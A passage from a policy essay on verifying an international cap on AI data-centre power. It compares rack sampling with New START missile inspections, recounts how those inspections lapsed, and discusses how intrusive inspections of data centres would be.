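This was a fairly weak test by the formula for racks. If one side had overloaded a tenth of its missiles and the other had checked ten at random in a year, the chance of finding at least one overloaded missile would have been 65%. A 95% chance would have required checking 29 missiles, which would have taken nearly three years. Both governments accepted this, presumably because they also had satellites and other intelligence, and because being caught even once would have had serious consequences. A power-cap treaty that checked 38 racks per visit would give more certainty from one visit than New START gave in a year.

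The inspections turned out to be fragile. Both sides paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to let them resume in August 2022, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 without inspections having resumed. The dispute followed a collapse in relations over the war in Ukraine and had little to do with how inspectors counted warheads.

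An adjusted cap could break down in the same way, but its drafters could make any lower efficiency factor expire unless inspectors had visited within, say, the past six months. If a government shut inspectors out of a CloudMatrix site, the site's allowance would then drop from 100 MW to the worst-case 43 MW. This would help only while the government stayed in the treaty and let the meters run.

### The objection that access is the real concession

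A critic of power caps could accept this arithmetic and still defend premise 5, arguing that a state makes the main concession when it lets foreign inspectors open server cabinets at all, and that checking 2,860 racks instead of 38 only adds labour. Wasil and colleagues suggest that how much intrusion a state will accept depends on how much it distrusts the other side and how seriously it takes the risks of AI. Neither factor has much to do with sample size. Once inspectors are inside, their government may also press for more access.

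Defenders of the cap can answer that inspections differ in frequency, scope and what they reveal, and that states have cared about such differences before. For example, the centrifuge halls of uranium enrichment plants contain closely guarded technology, and owners who would never have allowed permanent observers there have accepted an IAEA arrangement called limited frequency unannounced access. Inspectors can enter the halls at short notice to look around, take measurements and samples, and apply seals. The rules limit how often they enter and what they do there, so that they can detect misuse without learning how the machines work.

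The frequency of inspection differs just as sharply for data centres. Spot checks for an efficiency factor involve four visits a year to 38 racks, while Scher and colleagues want continuous physical access. The spot checks are also narrower in scope, since they don't cover code, training runs or customers.

The reply is weaker than it looks on what inspections reveal, because a confirmed chip type and a meter reading together give a rough number of chips, which is nearly as good as a count for most strategic purposes. Each chip's identity stays private, including its serial number, history and seller. That is valuable protection for an operator with smuggled hardware, but almost no protection for a government that wants to hide the size of its chip industry.

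A state can also keep inspectors out of a site by accepting the worst-case factor there, whereas under an inventory treaty a closed site would leave the registry incomplete. Only owners of less efficient chips gain by admitting inspectors, so most of the sites that do would probably be Chinese.
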